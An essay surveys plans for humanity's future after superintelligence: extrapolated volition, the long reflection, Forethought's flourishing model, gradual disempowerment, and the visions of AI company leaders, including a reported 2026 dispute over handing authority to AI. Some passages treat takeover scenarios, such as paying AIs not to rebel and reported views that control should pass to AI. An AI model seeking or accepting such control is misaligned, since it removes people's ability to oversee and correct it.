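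Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for everyone alive. It would predict what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had become the people we would like to be, and had matured further together. It would act where these wishes agree, though a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our remote descendants would love cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI would have good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but little reason to fill our lives with them.

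Two days after setting out these rules, Yudkowsky decided that most of them did not belong in the first version of the AI, because they might be hard to remove. He came to see the extrapolation as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out which procedure people would want in its place. The result might be a different AI, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. For the same reason, he rejected an AI that grants each person's wishes separately. A collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one, but people whose wishes were granted separately could not rewrite the rules that govern how those wishes interact.

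He wanted this escape route because he did not trust programmers' morals, including his own. He imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, not just those of their own side, so he thought he should do the same.

This is a good argument against programmers writing their own moral code into an AI, but they would still have a lot of influence. They would have to define what counts as having more knowledge, and Yudkowsky admits that different definitions might produce different final results. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The procedure also starts from living humans, so chimpanzees would get a say only if humans would wish to give them one.

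Checking the result is a harder problem. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and approve or veto it. But he is sure that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. A judge who vetoed anything shocking would stop moral progress, while one who tolerated it might approve a prediction that had gone badly wrong.

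### People doing the reflecting

Ord and MacAskill want people to decide for themselves what future to pursue. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's task into three successive stages: making itself safe, working out what it wants, and achieving it. The second stage is the long reflection. MacAskill describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be.

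People who take part in a debate can see why they changed their minds, but they can't if an AI predicts the debate instead. A real debate takes much longer, though. On the total view this delay matters little, but it matters a great deal to people who would die of old age before the debate ended.

The long reflection also requires a society strong enough to stop anyone from seizing power or settling the galaxy before the reflection is over. Such a society will already have decided some important questions about authority. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent values from being locked in.

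By 2025 MacAskill doubted that people would have so much time. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", he and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. People would then face decisions in quick succession about new weapons, the status of digital minds and the ownership of space. Some of these decisions will come before there are superintelligent advisers to leave them to. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that he co-founded, that he calls this field "AGI preparedness".

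### Survival multiplied by quality

In August 2025 Forethought published "Better Futures", a series of essays on improving the future that humanity will have if it survives. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, gives a simple model of the choice between this work and preventing catastrophe:

expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

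*S*, for Surviving, is the probability that no event this century locks in a future with almost no value. *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future's value. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that a takeover by AIs whose civilisation has no value counts as a failure to survive, even if some humans live through it.

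Suppose that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so that the future is worth 8% of the best one.

| Change | *S* | *F* | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Make the surviving future perfect | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| Raise survival by one percentage point | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Raise quality by one percentage point | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.088 | 0.008 |

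Perfecting the future that survivors would have gains 36 times as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. The exact ratio depends on the estimates used, but perfecting the future gains more whenever humanity's chance of surviving (*S*) is larger than the fraction of the best future it would then achieve (*F*), because *S*(1 − *F*) is then larger than *F*(1 − *S*). For someone who puts survival at 5% and quality at 10%, removing the risk gains 0.095 and perfecting the future only 0.045. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people that pessimistic about survival.

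The ratio measures how much there is to gain and leaves out how much anyone can achieve. In the example, closing 1% of the gap in quality is worth as much as removing 36% of the risk, so work on quality could be 36 times less effective and still do as much good. Forethought regards ratios from about 2 to 9,801 as reasonable and leans towards 100, but concedes that the case is weakest on whether such work can succeed. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, while giving rights to AI or governing space takes laws and often treaties. New fields also take years to develop, and superintelligence may arrive before then.

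MacAskill and Trammell add that the two factors are probably correlated. In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe has then most likely saved a badly run world, so the expected quality of what they saved is 1.9%, not the 10% average of the two worlds. This strengthens the case for working on quality, but also suggests that the two goals overlap, since turning a badly run world into a well-run one would improve both factors.

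### Where the 10% comes from

The low figure for quality depends on an unusual way of measuring value. One future is worth 10% of another if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the other and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of one of the essays, grants that most people's intuitions strongly favour the certainty of a world of free, healthy and happy people living in peace over a 10% chance of the very best world. Those intuitions imply that the peaceful world is worth well over 10% of the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the intuitions are mistaken and give two arguments.

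One argument is that a future can go wrong in many separate ways, and that its value is more like a product than a sum. If ten issues matter and society gets 80% of the way on each, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. The issues include the treatment of digital minds and the size of the population. On the total view, a small and very happy population misses out on nearly all the possible value, while on some rival views a vast population of less happy people does. A society could therefore lose most of the available value without anyone in it noticing. But the low figure depends largely on multiplying the scores. If the ten issues contributed separately to the total, the same society would score 80%.

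The other argument divides moral views into "fussy" ones, on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" ones. The total view is fussy because coming close to the best future requires using nearly every reachable galaxy for whatever produces the most well-being. A view that sets an upper limit on value is also fussy if the limits apply to good and bad things separately. On one natural version, a future isn't mostly great if even one part in 10²² of all resources is used for bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the remaining easygoing views implausible, partly because they imply strange things about very bad futures. But many people outside philosophy probably hold an easygoing view, and they have no reason to accept the 10%, which, like the astronomical estimates, depends on something close to the total view.

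A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it, but in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will. Almost everyone now agrees that health and wealth are good, since both are useful for nearly any purpose, but this agreement may end once people have plenty of both. People whose values are similar now may also come to disagree more as those values continue to change. Enhancement and uploading could widen the differences, because people might turn themselves into very different kinds of being. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too alien to act on. If there are none, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same conclusions on reflection.

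They are more hopeful about trade. People with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a pleasant utopia and leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Trade helps less when groups all want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. It also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care give in.

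MacAskill put *F* below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, raised it to nearly 10% when he first heard some of these arguments, and settled on 5–10% after studying them. His estimate is a rough judgment, since it rose about tenfold without any new data. But the comparison with survival doesn't require much precision, because most people put *S* above 80%, and *F* would have to be higher than *S* to reverse the result.

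A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing futures with a low *F* as barren, because a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far happier and freer than ours.

### How early choices could last

Many longtermists focus on extinction because they expect the effects of everything else to fade over time. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that history has been so changeable partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that stay loyal to them. He argues that technology could remove all three limits.

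Transhumanists hoped for several of the technologies MacAskill lists. If Stalin had been able to upload himself, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A dictator who could design new people would not need to spy on the population, because they would sincerely approve of the regime. Believers who could edit their own minds might make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable. Bostrom counted longer lives and control over one's own nature among the main benefits of the future. MacAskill does not deny that they are benefits, but here he treats both as ways for today's values to become permanent.

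Temporary control could become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty years to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", which echoes "longevity escape velocity", the life-extension movement's name for the point at which medicine adds years of life faster than people live them.

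### A waystation instead of a utopia

Forethought defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill compares it to high ground that people lost in the wilderness can climb for a view before they know where they want to go. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he requires the society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. That is a high bar, since our own world scores 8% in the example above, and a society with a 90% chance of survival would need a quality of about 56%.

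The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer insists that it be long, because superintelligent help might let people do a lot of thinking in a short time. Another candidate is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which people form communities with different ideals, anyone may leave a community, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, but the ideal societies of the past, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look unpleasant, and ours would probably look just as bad to wiser descendants. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problems one by one, an approach that Karl Popper recommended and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. It cannot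 help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

That is a little unfair to the reformers, who can rank problems by urgency and would also want to prevent wars and reduce catastrophic risks. The two approaches differ most when solving a problem now would close off later choices. A reformer might let companies claim the resources of the solar system to end poverty sooner, while someone aiming at viatopia would worry about who would own everything afterwards.

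MacAskill's provisional list begins with conditions that are useful to a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. The rest help a society choose its direction well, such as open options, a habit of reflection, debates that better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to protect all of this.

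Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" asked its readers for longer lives, greater minds and deeper pleasures. MacAskill's list includes the technology that could provide these, but not the enhancements themselves. He treats technological capability as a means to whatever people decide they want, so the list fits a society that rejects enhancement as well as one that embraces it. His whole plan is to go slowly, which the letter mentions only as a brief warning, and he doesn't describe a paradise.

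### Can a waystation be neutral?

The plan favors some values over others even though it doesn't describe a paradise. A community that regards modern technology as corrupting would not see more of it as useful, whatever the community's aims. Someone who believes God has already revealed how to live may see a society of endless questioning as a temptation. Forethought suspects that most people would either see no point in open-ended moral reflection or not want to act on its results. The threshold also depends on values, because judging whether a society is halfway to the best future requires some idea of which futures are good.

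MacAskill can fairly reply that every alternative also favours somebody, and that viatopia at least lets the losers argue their case again. This reply is persuasive when the alternative is a single group's utopia, but less persuasive to people who want something permanently forbidden, because they lose for as long as the question stays open.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that it is itself utopian to expect humanity to hold a productive discussion about where it wants to go. Another liked viatopia's openness and wanted it to last forever, fearing that a viatopia might eventually commit to something that only looked like a grand vision. Permanent openness would avoid a final mistake, but it would also rule out futures that require commitment.

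### Competition without a conspiracy

All these plans assume that people will still be in charge when the time comes to reflect. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Governments now need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people power over institutions that might otherwise ignore them. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at each role, institutions that rely on it will outcompete those that don't, and people will lose that power. Companies could also use their wealth to influence governments once neither needs ordinary people.

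In such a world people might debate the good life as long as they liked without affecting what happens. Forethought recognises a version of this danger, in which evolutionary forces rather than anyone's choice determine the future, even if nearly everyone shares the same moral view.

The obvious remedy is to slow down, and in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) MacAskill considers whether rivals could agree to do so. If either the United States or China slows down, the other may be tempted to race ahead. But he expects both governments to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and each would probably soon discover if the other cheated. They would therefore be playing the same game repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He also suggests rules requiring people to supervise robots' work.

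This answers the problem of two rival governments better than the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which many firms and officials each replace a few people for sensible reasons. A supervision rule would preserve some of people's power, but a country that adopted it alone would fall behind. The objection is a reason to protect people's bargaining power early rather than to give up on planning, because a long reflection would come too late if it began after people had lost that power.

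### Who gains from delay

Postponing decisions can also help people who are already powerful, because they stay in power in the meantime. One of Forethought's proposals is for a leading country to get far enough ahead to be able to pause. MacAskill concedes that this might produce a single extremely powerful actor, and would accept such plans only if power remains divided within the leading country or among a group of democracies.

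The effect of a delay depends on what people delay. If governments postpone the division of space, they hold back whoever has the best rockets, who could otherwise be the first to capture most of the Sun's energy and then outgrow everyone else without using force. But if governments later auction the stars, the people who grew rich during the delay will buy them.

MacAskill's best answer is to make early arrangements expire. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date is useful only if the people in charge are willing to obey it, and lock-in escape velocity describes what happens when they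 aren't.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the more general concern that nobody can foresee the effects of acting now. A space treaty signed today might block a better one that superintelligent AI could have helped write. This is a reason to prefer treaties that expire, but it is also a reason to doubt confident claims that any particular treaty will improve the distant future.

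### Proposals from 2026

In February 2026 MacAskill discussed what viatopia would involve with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the main open questions were who should hold power, including whether AIs and future generations should have a share, and when and how people should make the major decisions. His model was the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which established a process for making decisions rather than a particular outcome. But the delegates barred any amendment before 1808 that would stop the import of slaves, so their process also protected a particular outcome, which its victims had no part in choosing.

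Forethought has also designed an international project to build superintelligence, led mainly by democracies. MacAskill told Wiblin that he thinks it would be safer than a project run by the United States alone, though not necessarily the ideal option. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about one in 3,000. The true figure is probably much higher, because the chances would not be independent if every government faced the same temptation from the technology. Critics called the plan dystopian because the project would have to suppress its competitors, and MacAskill agreed that the risk of a power grab was the main worry.

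Another proposal is to pay AIs not to rebel. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will accept only an offer of more than $500 trillion. If it instead values each doubling of its wealth equally, and would be left with $1 million after a failed attempt, it should settle for about $32 billion. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AIs to dislike risk. The AIs would also need to believe that people will pay. He suggests that non-profit institutions hold the money, like those that exist in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Developers could also adopt a phrase that they promise never to use in a deceptive test.

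MacAskill's other work that year, listed on his Forethought page, includes "Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness", written with Moorhouse, and papers with Tom Davidson on the character of AI systems. MacAskill expects AIs to advise voters and heads of state, so the AIs' dispositions could affect how well people reflect. He wants AIs to encourage users to consider other people's interests, without promoting a particular moral theory.

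In April he published "The Saturation View", a theory of population ethics in which variety is valuable in itself and each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. The theory limits how much value a future can have, so it avoids the fanatical gambles that are a problem for the total view. It also implies that filling the galaxies with copies of the single happiest life would be a poor use of them. Its main drawback, he told Wiblin, is that it also limits how much additional suffering can matter when that kind of suffering already exists, however many beings endure it.

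## What the leaders of AI companies promise for the world after AGI

MacAskill wants people to put off choosing humanity's long-term future until they can think more clearly. The leaders of the top AI companies have already described the future they want. They promise cures for most diseases, enormous wealth and sometimes a merger of people and machines. Much of this resembles transhumanism, and several of the founders had dealings with transhumanists, but neither fact shows where a founder's beliefs came from.

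### Who met, read and funded whom

DeepMind has the most direct link to transhumanism. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, held a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke there in 2010, the year they started the company. They used the trip to approach Peter Thiel, an investor who funded the institute, and he became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By then Google's co-founder Larry Page had personally recruited Ray Kurzweil, as Torres (2026) recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

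Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it in early 2015. That December they helped found OpenAI. Altman later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. *Superintelligence* is mostly a warning, so it helps explain why OpenAI's founders feared AI, but not why they expected so much good from it.

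Anthropic has ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, and its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund work on existential risk. Amodei mentions in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he was an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the most effective health charities. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he thanks Nick Beckstead for comments on a draft. Beckstead's dissertation argued for the importance of the far future.

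These connections don't prove that the founders took their hopes from transhumanists. Thiel's investment shows only that the Summit was a good place to find money for an unfashionable project, and a donor to GiveWell may care mainly about malaria. Amodei also cites an influence from the opposing side, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that he read about 25 years ago. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed Joy, who wanted people to give up whole fields of technology. Amodei says the essay had "a profound impact" on him, although he found it too pessimistic.

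### Altman's merger

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), took it for granted that people would build something cleverer than themselves unless they destroyed themselves first. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, he reasoned, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do.)

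Moravec had also wanted people to join the machines rather than fall behind them, but Altman's idea of merging is much looser. It could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. If that counts as merging, then merging offers no protection, because people who cannot put down their phones have not gained any influence over the companies that program them. To prevent a conflict, a merger would have to give people control over what the AI does, and Altman does not explain how it would.

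Torres reads Altman's post as a plan to turn humanity into software. The best evidence for this reading comes from outside the post. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose. This shows what Altman has wanted for himself, rather than a plan for humanity. Torres also writes that, by Altman's own account, the best case is one in which AI enslaves and then eliminates the rest of us. However, the best case Altman describes in the post is a single team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

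He has since put money into the idea. OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-implant company, in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach*, the company had considered altering some brain cells with gene therapy, then detecting and influencing their activity with an ultrasound device in the head.

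OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) does not mention merging. Its most transhumanist phrase is the hope that AGI will help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe", to a degree that probably nobody can yet picture. The rest is mostly about procedure. OpenAI wants to release stronger systems gradually, so that people can work out together what they want while the stakes are still low. Ord's long reflection has a similar purpose, but he wants humanity to be safe before it starts, whereas OpenAI expects people to reflect while companies keep releasing more powerful AI.

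In 2017 Altman noticed that people were avoiding the word "singularity", perhaps because it now felt uncomfortably real. He used it again in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), with a different meaning. Vinge had used the word for a point beyond which nobody could foresee events, but Altman writes that "we are past the event horizon" and forecasts what comes next, including AI with original insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He describes the singularity as a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

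An exponential curve looks the same from every point, but this is not much comfort. If the amount of change doubles every year, people in the tenth year have to adapt to 512 times as much as people in the first. Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything. He expects that in the 2030s intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" and people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He suggests that by 2035 people might be starting to colonise space or connecting their brains to computers, and that some will choose to "plug in".

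Altman's plan is for developers to first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what people collectively want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem. In *Thanks For the Memos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be.

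### Amodei's medicine without the science fiction

Amodei gives four reasons for having said little about the benefits of AI before 2024. He thinks companies can do more to change the risks than the benefits, which market forces will mostly deliver anyway. He also thinks praising one's own product looks like propaganda, and he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets bringing their people to salvation. Finally, he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, a tone "featuring e.g. uploaded minds, space exploration, or general cyberpunk vibes". He doesn't call these technologies impossible, but he thinks the tone makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

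Dario Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think such an AI would transform the world within days, because cells would still grow at their own speed, experiments often have to follow one another, some data do not exist yet, and people and laws cause delays. He therefore thinks forecasters should ask how much faster each task would go with more intelligence.

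He thinks AI could speed up progress in biology at least tenfold. He estimates that over half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A few people make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of cleverness has been holding the field back, AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The late discoveries are good evidence that clever people miss things, but the sample includes only successes, and nobody can count the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

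Amodei expects this "compressed 21st century" to end most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls the last prediction "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But that trend is weak evidence for another doubling. If half of a population dies at 5 and half at 75, life expectancy is 40. Saving all the children raises it to 75, but it can then rise further only if people age more slowly. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing requires different methods, and he points to drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. An equal gain would extend a 75-year human life to between 94 and 113 years.

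Amodei adds that once people live to 150, they may reach "escape velocity", and most people now alive could live as long as they want. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. The same prospect is central to Bostrom's calculation of how much risk the living should accept, but Amodei does not say what risk would be worth taking for it.

Amodei's predictions about health and the mind differ from Bostrom's mostly in tone. He predicts all three of the transformations in Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*. He thinks that besides living longer, people could probably improve their cognitive abilities "across the board", and that moments of love, beauty and creative inspiration could fill more of their lives. Someone who lived in good health for as long as they wanted would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition.

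He has changed the content in other ways. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably more than a decade of AI-assisted research away, and he leaves out space. He spends much of the essay on poverty, democracy and people who refuse new technology, which the letter does not discuss. His moral argument starts from a claim almost everyone accepts, that children should not die of preventable diseases, and does not depend on the total view or on 10⁵² future lives. By 2026 he was warier of enhancement. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, includes much longer lives and higher intelligence among the possible dangers. Amodei worries that efforts to make people cleverer could also make them unstable or hungry for power, and he finds some risks of uploading "disquieting".

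Near the end of his 2024 essay, Amodei compares his ideals to those of the Culture, the spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels, and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule to avoid science fiction. He praises the Culture's fairness, cooperation and autonomy but does not mention that superintelligent machines make most of its important decisions.

### Four other leaders

In interviews in 2025, Hassabis said that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade, and that people might begin to spread through the galaxy from 2030. Musk wants to settle Mars and connect brains to computers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" in a letter in July 2025. He wants to give everyone an AI that helps them to pursue their own goals, perhaps through glasses that capture what the wearer sees, and he contrasted this with plans to automate all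 valuable work centrally.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder and now the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence" as an alternative to the other leaders' visions. It would always serve people, have limited autonomy and work on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease and producing clean energy. He promises many of the same benefits as the others and differs mainly in how much independence he would give the AI. He and Hassabis differ on this even though they founded the same company, which is another reason not to infer a leader's vision from the circles he came from.

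| Theme | Altman | Amodei | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | Expects cures, but gives no lifespan in these essays | About 150 years, then perhaps as long as people want | Hassabis: an end to all disease, perhaps within a decade |
| Enhancement | Genetic enhancement "is going to happen" | Better moods and minds, and control over one's own body, with risks | Zuckerberg: a personal AI rather than a changed body |
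| Uploading | Would love it for himself | Possible, but later and with disquieting risks | No part of Suleyman's plan |
| Space | Settlement might begin by about 2035 | Left out | Musk: Mars. Hassabis: the galaxy |
| Abundance | Cheap intelligence and energy for everyone | 20% yearly growth in poor countries as a "dream scenario" | Suleyman: plentiful clean energy |
| Merger | The best case in 2017, and slow and optional in 2025 | Not proposed | Musk: brain implants |
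| Who governs | Humanity, with wide freedom for users | Elected governments, led by a coalition of democracies | Suleyman: people, with AI kept subordinate |

The leaders agree most about health and wealth, which nearly everybody wants, and least about merging and space.

### The dispute of November 2026

Who should govern after AGI became a public dispute in November 2026. On 18 November, at a *New York Times* event with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that both men thought handing it over was a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). They differed only about the risks and safeguards. Altman also said that month that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's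 AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

Three days later, Axios published Mills's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. They reason that if AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. By analogy, they say people should drive less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer.

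Mills also cited Amodei's own words. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said that AI should take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. An old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

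This is reasonable evidence that the idea has supporters at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of how many it has or whether Amodei is one of them. "A consensus among some employees" could mean a few people or most of the staff. Mills also cites the suggestion in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI systems might one day distribute resources to humans. Amodei lists this as one of several possible economies, all with "tons of possible problems", and says elsewhere in the essay that governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI. But he also imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries grow, if those countries want them. Mills reports that Amodei has said people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

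Amodei answered the same day in a post on X. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This rejects the first step of the employees' argument, that making better decisions is enough to give an AI the right to rule.

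Amodei then distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had used the phrase "surrender human free will" a week earlier. Amodei said he had mixed views about letting AI complete tasks, because it could save many lives but companies might need to slow some uses to protect jobs.

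The distinction is sound for cars. Passengers agree that they want to arrive alive, so accident statistics can show whether the machine drives better than they do, but voters disagree about what a government should achieve, so no statistic can show that an AI is better at choosing for them. The distinction is less clear for a central banker or an autonomous weapon, which carries out its task by making decisions about people's livelihoods or lives. Amodei's strategy for international security is also hard to reconcile with it. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and set the terms on which AI enters the world, though most of the people affected would have no vote in those democracies.

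Governments could also lose control one task at a time. If AI drafts the laws, collects the taxes and commands the drones, elected ministers may keep their legal authority but be unable to check or refuse anything. Kulveit and colleagues described this as gradual disempowerment, and Amodei shares part of the worry. He wrote in January 2026 that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and might stop working if that need disappeared. A rule that lets AI do tasks but not govern does not address that danger, because people's bargaining power comes from doing those tasks.

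The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. It also raises a hard case that involves his own company, AI that builds its own successors. Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on such AI and said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing stated that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Writing code under supervision isn't full autonomy, but without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to reaching it.

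In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also accuses some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He says they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Suleyman, whose own programme promises human control, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

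The charge is only partly fair to Altman. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity", so he did not invent the position for this dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports a more definite proposal that he and Brockman made on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. The 2023 document had also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Such an agreement would restrict OpenAI's products as well as its rivals', but only if the rivals sign it.

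Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, told Axios that expecting humans to hand control to AI is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks it would be good. Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing control to AI as a goal, so the leaders' public disagreement is more about who can be trusted to prevent AI rule than about whether AI should rule.

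### Inherited belief or commercial persuasion

Torres thinks these visions are a faith that Silicon Valley inherited, and calls it "digital eschatology", a belief about the end of the present world and the start of a digital one. The strongest evidence is that some leaders held such views before they had anything to sell. Altman spoke of uploading minds and merging with machines years before ChatGPT existed. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he has also said that the good case is so good that describing it makes you sound "like a really crazy person". This suggests he believes it, since someone who only wanted to sell AI would have chosen a promise that was easier to sell.

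But the leaders' essays do not support Torres's claim that nearly everyone in the industry agrees that the age of biological humans is ending. Amodei describes a future full of biological humans in excellent health. He also objects to "quasi-religious" thinking about AI, whether about salvation or doom. His objection doesn't prove that he avoids such thinking himself, especially as he ends his 2024 essay by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty", but people can hope to cure cancer without holding any special creed.

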